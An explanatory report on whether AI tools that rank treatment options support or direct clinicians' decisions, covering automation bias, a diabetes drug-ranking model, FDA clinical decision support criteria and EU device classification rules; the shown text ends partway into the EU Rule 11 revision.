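# Showing that AI systems that rank treatment options support clinical judgement rather than direct it

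## What does it mean to support a treatment decision rather than direct it?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations for decisions about care. Some CDS only gives warnings, such as drug allergy alerts. Other CDS, called ranking tools, uses a patient's data to list treatments in order of preference, starting with the top option. Regulators and hospitals often accept ranking tools on the understanding that the clinician still decides. That is easy to write into a policy but hard to check, because a clinician who signs every order may just be following the list.

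### From patient data to a list

A ranking tool takes in data about the patient, scores each treatment option, sorts the options by score, and displays the list. Nearly all the engineering goes into the scoring. Sorting takes only a line of code, but it turns a handful of estimates into a ranking that places one option above the others.

One real case is the choice of a second drug for type 2 diabetes. Most patients start on metformin, and when it no longer controls their blood sugar, the doctor adds another drug. National guidelines tell doctors to choose that drug by the patient's characteristics, but according to *Comparative effectiveness of alternative second-line oral glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes*, there is limited evidence to guide the choice. Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025) aimed to provide more in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features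 to optimise prescribing*. Their model uses nine routine facts about a patient: age, sex, years with diabetes, body mass index and five blood measurements. For each of five drug classes, it predicts the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, a year after starting the drug, and it ranks the class with the lowest prediction first. The model is a regression that the researchers fitted to 100,107 occasions on which patients in England had started one of these drugs.

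Tools differ in how they rank treatments. In a rule-based tool, experts write the rules by hand (if kidney function is below this level, drop drug A; if weight is a concern, move drug B up), and anyone willing to work through them can retrace the result. A statistical tool like the diabetes model learns its weights from past patients, and its score estimates something measurable, so researchers can later compare it with what happened. Developers first train language models, by contrast, to predict the next word of a text. When asked to rank treatments, a language model writes out a ranked list, and it may never compute a separate score for each option. Any percentages beside the drugs may also be predicted text, unless someone has connected the model to a statistical tool. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers often cannot trace how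 a particular input to such a model leads to a particular output.

### A near tie that looks like a winner

In an invented example, a tool ranks four fictional second-line diabetes drugs by the predicted chance that a patient reaches her blood sugar target on each.

| Place | Drug | Predicted chance of reaching the target | Lead over the next drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 62% | 2 points |
| 2 | B | 60% | 9 points |
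| 3 | C | 51% | 11 points |
| 4 | D | 40% | |

A display that shows only the order makes the gaps between treatments look equal when they aren't. A doctor would have to give A rather than B to fifty patients like this one for one extra patient to reach the target, but would have to give A rather than D to only about five. These figures are right only if the percentages are exact. If each percentage could be off by five points in either direction, B might well be the better drug, and the list would still show A on top.

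Real tools often produce near ties. Dennis and colleagues' model identifies a best drug class however small its lead. In 23.6% of 212,166 prescriptions, a single class led every other class by at least 3 mmol/mol, the smallest difference they treat as clinically relevant. In *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on an illustrative patient, a 58-year-old woman. One drug class came out slightly ahead, but its margin of error overlapped with those of two others. For such a patient, they suggest considering her own preferences, for example whether she would rather take a tablet or an injection.

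The ranking also leaves out other outcomes that patients care about, because the score in the invented example covers only one. Suppose A is an injection that often causes nausea and costs more, while B is a daily tablet. If the patient would give up more than two percentage points in the chance of the scored outcome to avoid the injection, B is the better drug for her, even if every prediction is accurate.

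Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want doctors to weigh their predictions alongside side effects, cost and protection of the heart and kidneys. Their data also show how much a ranking based on one outcome can differ from practice. Doctors working without the model started patients on the drug class it would have ranked first in only 15.2% of cases. DPP-4 inhibitors made up 39% of the prescriptions used to build the model, but it ranked them first only 12 times in 212,166. Some of that gap is presumably prescribing that the model could improve, and some is presumably doctors weighing things that the score leaves out. The ranking alone can't distinguish between the two. Scoring more outcomes wouldn't settle the matter either, because the best drug for one outcome may not be the best for another, as Mori and colleagues point out, and someone would still have to weigh the outcomes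 against each other.

### Three meanings of "the clinician decides"

People who say that the clinician decides may have any of three things in mind.

In one sense, a system supports a decision if the clinician keeps authority over it. Nothing happens until she chooses, and she is free to choose any drug. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a human in this position as a gate, because the process yields no decision without her contribution. They write that a mandatory sign-off is enough to make someone a gate, however routine it has become.

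Support also requires that the clinician's choice could have differed from the tool's. Permission to differ is not enough, because it must be true that the same clinician, in the same circumstances, would have chosen something else if the tool had ranked a poor option first.

Finally, the clinician has her own reasons for choosing the drug. She can explain why it suits this patient without simply citing its place on the list.

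Suppose a doctor in a full clinic sees A at the top of the invented list, orders it and signs. She has complete authority over the decision, but she would have ordered B if a small change in the patient's weight had put B on top, or D if a software fault had put D there. When the patient asks why she is getting A, the doctor can only answer that the computer put it first. The doctor has authority, but she has no live alternative and no reasons for her choice. In the next room, a colleague discusses needles and tablets with a similar patient and also settles on A. The two signed orders are identical, and because A is a good choice, the patients' later blood tests won't distinguish the two doctors either.

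A doctor can hold final authority over a treatment decision and still do little of the deciding. *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* reports interviews in Singapore about a tool that recommends antibiotics. Most of the doctors interviewed felt that such a tool would not erode their autonomy over the final decision, since they would be liable for malpractice. One called the AI "just a tool to determine, by evidence, which is the best choice". Liability does show who holds the authority, but if the tool determines the best choice, the doctor has little left to do except agree.

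Reasons are the hardest of the three to assess, because a doctor can come up with them after seeing the ranking. If she reads the list and then looks for grounds to prefer A, she will find some, such as a weekly injection being easier to remember than a daily tablet. Had B been ranked first, she could have cited the comfort of a tablet just as sincerely. Baum and Laux observe that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. They don't treat judging through the system as a defect. A surgeon who operates with a digital overlay of the organs beneath the tissue is judging through a machine, and may be better for it. This becomes a problem when someone is relying on the human as an independent check.

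Research on responsibility supports keeping these meanings apart. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives two usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible: their actions caused the outcome, and they understood the situation well enough. In its experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Formal authority provides at most causal power, which is one of four things an effective overseer needs according to a list cited in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The others are access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

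*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) calls a system strictly supportive when it leaves the clinician's independent assessment and the available choices substantially unchanged. A system gains effective decision influence, in the paper's terms, when its output shapes which options people consider, how they rank them, or which one they prefer. A ranking tool may well meet that second definition, since its purpose is to order the options. But the paper judges a system by what happens in the workflow, which seems right because the same software could support decisions in one clinic and direct them in another.

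*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels, from informational support to autonomous management, based mainly on who may carry out an action and who must authorise it. It describes a tool's influence on decisions separately, so a ranking tool that prepares no orders would apparently stay at the second level, "advisory", even if clinicians followed it every time. The scale is useful for settling what software may do, but it doesn't show whether a doctor in a full clinic is actually making the decision.

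A serious objection to asking for reasons at all is that a tool's good record, if better than the doctor's, may be reason enough. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have autonomy only because it serves patients, and that medicine has long relied on proof that a treatment works without a full account of why. If a tool demonstrably leads to better decisions, they say, a doctor has no right to ignore it.

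In the invented example, this objection is partly right. The tool's record is a good reason to prefer A or B to D, where the gap is 22 points. It is a very weak reason to prefer A to B, and it has no bearing on needles. A doctor can reasonably defer to the score as far as it is informative, but beyond that she needs other reasons. Funer and Wiesing accept that a doctor may, and sometimes must, depart from the recommendation when she has arguments that it isn't best for the patient in front of her.

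### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully themselves. A clinician may follow wrong advice (an error of commission), for instance by ordering A for a patient whose notes rule it out, or miss something the system failed to flag (an error of omission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more errors when prescribing alerts failed to appear than when they had no decision support.

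A doctor using a ranking tool is most likely to overlook a drug that isn't on the list. Dennis and colleagues had to leave semaglutide and tirzepatide out of their model because they lacked data, though they describe tirzepatide and injected semaglutide as highly potent. A doctor who chose only from the model's five classes, based on its scores, could overlook both.

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's final answer to stay close to the first answer they saw. It doesn't require special trust in computers, since a colleague's passing remark can also cause it. A doctor may think hard about all four drugs but still start from drug A and ask whether she has enough reason to choose another, which she rarely will when the drugs are nearly tied.

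Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well and still be merely complying. Appropriate reliance requires them to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. These terms therefore apply only when there is a right answer. Automation bias and anchoring describe how people think, so they do not always require one. If treatments A and B are equally good for a patient, choosing A is not an error and does not count as over-reliance. Clinicians might still be drawn to A because the tool ranked it first, and this anchoring might show up clearly across many such patients.

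Whether clinicians defer to an AI system depends on their circumstances as well as their character. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* doubts that "they advise, clinicians decide" will describe what happens on real wards, and lists heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the factors that make automation bias more likely. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people, on a labelling task outside medicine, in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

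### Who needs the answer

A regulator has to judge a product before most of its users have used it. If clinicians check each recommendation, their checking is a safeguard and the software may need less scrutiny. If they don't, the score in effect determines the treatment, and that difference can matter legally. Baum and Laux note that, in a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

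Knowing whether a tool supports or directs treatment decisions would help a hospital choose whether to buy it and how to run it. Running it includes setting how long consultations last, whether one treatment takes more clicks to order than another, and what happens to a doctor who departs from the tool's ranking and whose patient does badly. Funer and Wiesing warn that without solid legal protection, doctors' fear of the consequences could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands".

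The clinician carries the liability and wants to know when she is judging and when she is deferring to the tool. Research findings differ on whether AI strengthens or limits doctors' autonomy. Four studies reviewed in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* reported that AI may strengthen it, particularly for less experienced doctors, by confirming their decisions or suggesting new possibilities. The doctors interviewed for *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* more often saw AI as a constraint. Several worried that they would have less room to depart from AI output once it becomes the norm.

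Whether a ranking supported or directed the decision also matters for the patient's consent. Funer and Wiesing stress that doctors owe patients the reasons behind a recommendation, and a treatment's place on a list is a weak reason. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the person operating the system. That focus overlooks the patient in the invented example, who could use the answer to ask better questions, such as how far ahead drug A was and whether anyone had considered that she might prefer a tablet.

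## Where do United States regulators draw the line?

In the United States, whether software supports or directs a clinician's judgement helps determine whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require a maker to show that a product is safe and effective, often before selling it. Congress has excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the definition of a device. Makers can sell this non-device CDS without the FDA's permission, so the agency doesn't have to check whether it ranks treatments well.

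### The four criteria

Congress created the exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
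2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends it to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and does not intend her to "rely primarily" on any of them when she decides about an individual patient.

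Congress didn't extend the exclusion to software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device. It also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a particular function to the FDA's oversight, after notice and a period for comment, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Guidance isn't binding, but it is the best indication a maker has of how the agency will treat a product.

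The first two criteria concern the data that go into the software. The diabetes model from the previous section would probably pass, because it uses facts such as age and body mass index along with single blood results, and the FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information. If a maker added readings from a continuous glucose monitor, the software would become a device, even though its influence on the doctor might not change, because the agency treats such repeated measurements as a pattern.

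### When a recommendation becomes a directive

The FDA reads Criterion 3 as covering software that may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but that the maker does not intend to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. A prioritized list of treatment options meets this criterion, and the agency gives examples for arthritis, glaucoma and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Software fails the criterion if it gives a specific output or directive, such as a radiotherapy plan for one patient.

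In the invented example from the previous section, a screen that lists drugs A, B, C and D in order would pass, but one that shows only "start drug A" would fail because B is also a reasonable choice. Yet the doctor in the full clinic would order A from either screen. The FDA draws its line according to the form of the output, which has some merit because a doctor who sees B on the screen can at least ask about it. But a maker could turn a directive into a list by adding drugs that hardly anyone would choose for the patient.

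The FDA's earlier guidance, from September 2022, gave makers a reason to do that. Software that made one specific recommendation failed Criterion 3, even if no other treatment was appropriate. Software that scored a patient's risk of a particular disease also failed. In 2026 the FDA kept the rule against specific outputs but said it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This is called enforcement discretion, and the agency could reverse it because the software is still legally a device.

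The examples of protected software are fairly generous. They include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway. Small changes can remove this protection. The antibiotic tool is no longer protected if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, nor is the back pain tool if the pain comes from a recent injury that may need immediate treatment.

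The FDA also moved time pressure and the level of automation from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. (The January correction deleted some leftover references to time-critical decisions.) The move makes sense because urgency doesn't change whether a tool gives advice, but it does take away the time to check that advice. The move also keeps the new discretion out of emergencies, because the discretion only covers tools that meet the remaining criteria. A tool that names one drug for a suspected stroke now fails Criterion 4, even if no other drug would do.

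This approach may not be coherent. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or specify who decides that only one option qualifies. If the software makes that judgement, it rules out the other options before the doctor looks at the screen, so she sees the fewest alternatives in the cases where the agency has relaxed its rules. The antibiotic example is hard to defend as a case with only one appropriate option, since several antibiotics are often suitable.

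Risk scores also fit the one-option rule awkwardly. The agency's examples of the rule include a prediction of future cardiovascular events, but a patient's chance of a heart attack isn't a treatment option, so it can't be the only appropriate one. It is also hard to tell which scores will qualify. The discretion can cover a prediction of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, but a prediction that a heart failure patient will need hospital care, based on data such as daily heart rate, fails both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. The agency says the heart failure prediction is a specific output and supports time-critical decisions, but it doesn't state how far ahead the software predicts.

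The FDA's 2022 rule was clearer but worse, because it encouraged makers to pad their lists of options and treated even simple risk scores as devices. Fixing those problems may justify some vagueness, though it leaves makers of borderline products with little certainty.

### What the clinician must be able to check

Criterion 4 is the closest the law comes to asking for independent review, meaning a clinician's own check of the basis for a recommendation, good enough to accept or reject it on its merits. To meet it, the FDA recommends that makers:

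- state the product's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients;
- identify the input data, and explain how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need;
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- show relevant facts about the individual patient in the output, including any data that are missing or unexpected.

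Makers may take another route if it also enables independent review.

For the diabetes model, a doctor would learn from these disclosures that the researchers fitted it to patients in England, and that one of her patient's blood results is missing. The disclosures should also make clear that the model can't rank tirzepatide. But the FDA's list doesn't specifically include the gap between the first and second drugs, or its margin of error. A maker could plausibly follow every recommendation and still present a near tie as a plain ranking from 1 to 4.

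The agency makes the same recommendations however complex the software is. It says that a summary of the general approach, which may be an AI technique, can be enough to explain the method. It also says that clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. The maker of a regression model can show this by listing how much each fact about the patient changed each drug's score. Researchers often can't trace how a language model gets from input to output, so its maker may have little to offer beyond reasons that the model itself has written. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians can use such reasons to check a ranking.

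Software for time-critical uses fails Criterion 4. The FDA reasons that clinicians in an emergency are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when they can't consider other information. One of its examples is software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and identifies whether to start a specific drug. That software is a device no matter how thoroughly its maker documents it.

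Most of the agency's examples of urgency concern the patient's condition, such as stroke, sepsis or a heart attack. Choosing a second diabetes drug can usually wait a day, so a tool that ranks such drugs can pass even in a clinic where appointments last eight minutes. But a doctor with eight minutes may be no more able to read a validation study than one in an emergency department.

### Two ranked lists, one of them a device

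The FDA illustrates Criterion 4 with software that recommends a prioritized list of approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer. The software takes the diagnosis and demographics from the medical record and analyses the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The FDA counts it as non-device CDS if it also meets the other criteria and gives the oncologist the following information.

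**Purpose and user.** The software clearly identifies its intended use, users and patients. The use isn't time-critical, and the agency expects the oncologist to have enough time and training to assess the studies. That expectation matters a lot because everything else on the list is material for her to read.

The software lists the diagnosis and demographics as the inputs to its search. An oncologist who knows that it used nothing else can tell that it did not take into account the patient's kidney function, her earlier treatments or her wish to keep working through treatment.

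The oncologist learns how the maker selected the studies and which full reports the software relies on. She gets a brief summary of each study's strength, covering how many patients it had, what outcomes it measured, whether it was randomised and what it compared the drug with. She also sees which details of the diagnosis and demographics the software searched for. She might notice that the top option ranks first because of one small trial with no comparison group.

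The software gives the basis for the order of its ranked list and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. If the best results for a drug come from patients in their fifties, an oncologist treating an 85-year-old has reason to hesitate. It also provides other considerations, such as the warnings and contraindications from each drug's approved labelling.

An oncologist who worked through all of this would have her own reasons for choosing a drug and could explain them to the patient. But it would take her a while, since a list of five drugs with three studies each would give her fifteen reports to open. The FDA does advise makers to avoid overloading users and to put the most relevant information first.

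In the contrasting example, the software produces a prioritized list of treatments for depression. It too analyses reported outcomes in a database of clinical studies and uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The maker has identified the purpose, users, patients and inputs, and the decision isn't urgent. But the FDA classes it as a device because the software doesn't make the full study reports available or identify the best-matching studies or considerations such as the labelling warnings.

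The maker might be able to fix both problems by adding some links and a few lines of text to the screen. The software would then no longer count as a device, even if its ranking stayed the same and no psychiatrist clicked on the links. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns investors that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change a product's regulatory status while the underlying technology stays the same.

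The FDA's example of software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram is a more telling case for tools that learn from past patients rather than from published trials. The maker trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. The FDA still considers it a device, because the clinician can't tell which parts of the radiologist's report and medical record the software uses, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. She also doesn't know whether the maker kept the development and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. A large dataset and a good overall result don't help her judge whether the software suits her patient.

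### A test of what the maker intends

None of the four criteria depends on how clinicians behave. Under Criterion 4, the maker must intend the software to enable independent review and must not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its recommendations. A product can meet both conditions even if every doctor who uses it orders the top option without reviewing it.

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about users when it writes that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to evaluate whether they meet Criterion 4. It doesn't specify the cases, set a pass mark, or ask for data on how often clinicians switch to the top option. Even a good usability test might only show that oncologists can find and understand the study reports when asked to, not whether they open them in an ordinary clinic.

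This is a little odd, because the FDA justifies its reading of Criterion 4 by citing automation bias, which is a tendency in how people behave. It then relies on disclosure and the absence of urgency to address this bias.

There are decent reasons for a test based on intention. A maker has to know whether its product is a device before launch, when it may have no data from ordinary use. How much clinicians rely on software also varies between clinics, so a test based on behaviour could make the same software a device in one hospital but not in another. The definition of a device has always depended on intended use, so Congress was following the usual approach.

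But those are reasons for using intention to decide which products the FDA oversees. Non-device status still isn't evidence that clinicians decide independently. In terms of the three meanings in the previous section, under Criterion 4 a clinician gets the materials to form her own reasons. That doesn't show that she uses them, or that she would have chosen differently if the software had ranked a poor option first. A hospital that wants to know those things will need other evidence. Because non-device CDS doesn't go through FDA review, the agency may never have had a reason to ask about them.

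### When the tool also drafts the order

Many systems can now do more than rank options. A tool that ranks drug A first might also fill in the prescription for the doctor to sign. The January guidance doesn't clearly address this design, and none of the agency's examples covers a ranked list in which only the top option comes with an order attached. The FDA accepts order sets "for an HCP [health care professional] to choose from", so a menu of ready-made orders can be acceptable. A single completed order for drug A looks much more like a specific treatment output, and the one-option discretion wouldn't apply where drug B is also appropriate.

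The FDA took up a related question in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. The paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and proposes no change of policy. The agency invites comments on topics including a way of assessing risk along two axes.

Risk rises along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks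 low. Advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, although the software only provides information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that starts a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke, because a mistake with the antibiotics would probably do less harm.

A tool that drafts an order and waits for a signature seems to belong under supervised action, though one could argue that a draft is only very directive information until somebody signs it. The classification matters because the agency is considering asking for more evidence as a product moves up the grid.

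The FDA's account of directiveness is less favourable to ranking tools than Criterion 3 is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency treats directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or oriented towards action, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "consider". A list of named drugs in order of preference for one patient is specific, personal and oriented towards action. So a ranking that counts as support under the January guidance could be fairly directive on the August paper's scale.

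Disclaimers don't help much either. Innolitics reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive. Hall Render says more cautiously that it "may not" do so. The example concerns patients, but the reasoning seems to apply to clinicians too. A line under the ranking that reads "the final decision rests with the clinician" states who has authority but leaves drug A just as prominent.

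The two FDA documents don't formally conflict, because the grid applies only to software that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the framework for not helping developers determine whether their software is a device at all. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the agency mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. The grid would therefore not apply to a ranking tool that meets the four criteria, however directive its output.

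For tools that do reach the FDA, the agency might ask for something closer to evidence of how clinicians behave. Innolitics lists automation bias among the things the agency would want makers to examine when they test how a device communicates. The agency also describes ways to confirm performance in clinical settings, but not all of them could reveal over-reliance. In a shadow deployment, for instance, the software runs on real patients while its outputs stay hidden from the people treating them. That can show whether the rankings are accurate, but not whether clinicians would rely on them too much.

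Liu and Liu offer a finer scale for tools that prepare or carry out actions. Their five levels appear below, with invented examples for a diabetes tool.

| Level | Name | What the diabetes tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the patient's blood results beside the national guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Rank drugs A, B, C and D |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order for drug A and hold it until the doctor authorises it |
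| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjust the dose within agreed limits without asking each time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the patient's treatment over months and revise the plan as it goes |

Software moves from A1 to A2 when it prepares an action that a computer system can execute. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for that particular case before the order goes out. Software moves from A2 to A3 when it may act without such authorisation at the time. Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task and an action within a given workflow, so the same product could be at A1 for choosing a drug and at A3 for reminding the patient about a blood test.

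The word "informed" matters here because a doctor could sign forty prepared orders at the end of a clinic without reading them. The tool would formally still be at A2, since nothing goes out without her signature. But she would have delegated the decisions, and the hospital would be running something much like A3 without having agreed to it or put A3's limits in place. Compared with a plain list, a draft order for drug A leaves the doctor's authority unchanged but gives the tool another way to influence her, because prescribing drug B takes extra work.

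### What physicians and industry told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way to manage risk and decide how much evidence to expect, but doesn't want them to become a new de facto classification system. It agrees with the FDA about disclaimers but argues that the line between non-directive and action-directing output "is not self-evident", and it asks for objective criteria with worked examples. Without them, it expects makers to describe similar products differently and reviewers to have no common standard. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products to fit the categories rather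 than to address the risk. The depression example suggests that this worry is reasonable, since a few extra disclosures could change the software's legal status without changing how doctors use it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the agency to settle whether each function is a device before applying the grid, and not to treat the use of generative AI as decisive. It argues that the assessment of consequences should reflect the path from an output to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. That is fair if the person really reviews it, but otherwise the maker gets credit for a review that doesn't happen. The Chamber does list "the degree of user reliance" and "meaningful human oversight" among the factors relevant to validation and monitoring, which would give the FDA some grounds for asking device makers how clinicians use their devices.

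Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This position is in tension with the Chamber's. If regulators ask less of makers because clinicians review the output, they rely more on clinicians to catch what the makers missed. Who should be liable when a clinician fails to catch it is a separate question.

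The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. On 13 October it released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that its central principle is that such a system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Providers would define what the AI may do and what oversight it needs, and revisit both as the evidence changes. The framework is not binding, but unlike the four statutory criteria, it calls for a system's authority to be tested in use.

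Formal policy on generative AI may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the January guidance matters to companies deciding whether their product is a device, and Legal 500 treated it as current in November 2026.

Congress may redraw the line first. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes Senator Bill Cassidy's discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which was open for comment until 1 December. The bill would specify which AI-based health products fall under the FDA and which fall under the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which oversees health records technology. The Senate health committee says it aims to scrutinize higher-risk tools rigorously while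 making lower-risk ones easier to get.

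## Where do Europe and other countries draw it?

In the European Union, helping clinicians check the basis for a tool's rankings doesn't exempt the tool from device regulation. The chemotherapy software that the FDA counts as non-device CDS would be a medical device in Europe, and an independent body would have to assess it before sale. The AI Act and data protection law separately address clinicians' reliance on such tools.

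### Rule 11 and the harm a wrong decision could do

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a maker has to work out whether its software is a device, and then which risk class it belongs to. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) explains both steps. The group is made up of member state representatives, and its guidance isn't binding.

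Whether software is a device depends on its intended purpose. Decision support software that combines medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend treatment is a device, even if the clinician can review its reasoning. A library of generic treatment pathways isn't, because it isn't directed at individual patients.

Rule 11 of the MDR then sets the class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Under the guidance, the harm must be reasonably likely to follow from a decision based on wrong information.

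The software's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. Makers certify only class I devices themselves, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health technology companies. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices) must be involved.

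### Informing, driving and treating

The guidance assigns class IIa to software that ranks all the available chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation. A literal reading of Rule 11 would put many cancer tools in class III, because choosing the wrong chemotherapy can kill. The guidance bases its classification on a framework published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators.

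The framework combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the significance of the software's information. Software "informs" clinical management if it sets out options or gathers relevant information without triggering immediate or near-term action. It "drives" clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by supporting the safe and effective use of a medicine. It "treats or diagnoses" if people will use its output to take immediate or near-term action. The guidance matches these categories to the European classes as follows.

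| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Under the guidance, the BRCA tool is in class IIa because it only informs the treatment of a critical disease. So in Europe, describing a tool as supportive can reduce the scrutiny it gets but doesn't exempt it from regulation.

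A ranked list seems to fit two of the definitions, because it tells the oncologist what her options are and also guides her towards the next treatment, which is presumably the purpose of ranking them. Under the guidance, an app that detects abnormal heartbeats counts as driving clinical management, and so belongs in class IIb, if its information is meant to guide a physician's diagnosis. It is hard to see why ranking a patient's drugs should then count only as informing management.

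### Classifying the diabetes tool

If the invented diabetes tool uses the same patient data as Dennis and colleagues' model, much of that data comes from blood tests. This raises a preliminary problem because the EU has a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostic devices (the IVDR), which also covers software that predicts a patient's response to treatment from laboratory results.

Under the guidance, the maker of software that uses mixed data should weigh which sources matter most to the result. A Down's syndrome risk calculator falls under the IVDR because blood markers are decisive, even though it also uses ultrasound measurements. An intensive care risk score that relies mainly on vital signs stays under the MDR. If blood results largely determined the ranking of the diabetes drugs, the maker might have to follow the IVDR, which has its own classes from A to D.

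If the MDR applies, the tool most likely belongs in class IIa. A bad ranking would typically leave the patient with high blood sugar until a later test prompted a change of drug, which is usually recoverable. The disputed categories also make little difference, because a tool belongs in class IIa whether it informs or drives, unless the situation is critical.

Two changes could raise the tool's classification. If one of the drugs could cause dangerously low blood sugar, a notified body might argue that a wrong choice risks serious deterioration, which would put the tool in class IIb. If the tool also prepared an order for drug A, the maker would have a harder time claiming that the output doesn't trigger near-term action.

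As under the US criteria, how doctors behave has no bearing on any of this.

### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to align classes better with clinical risk and the IMDRF's categories, but admitted it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

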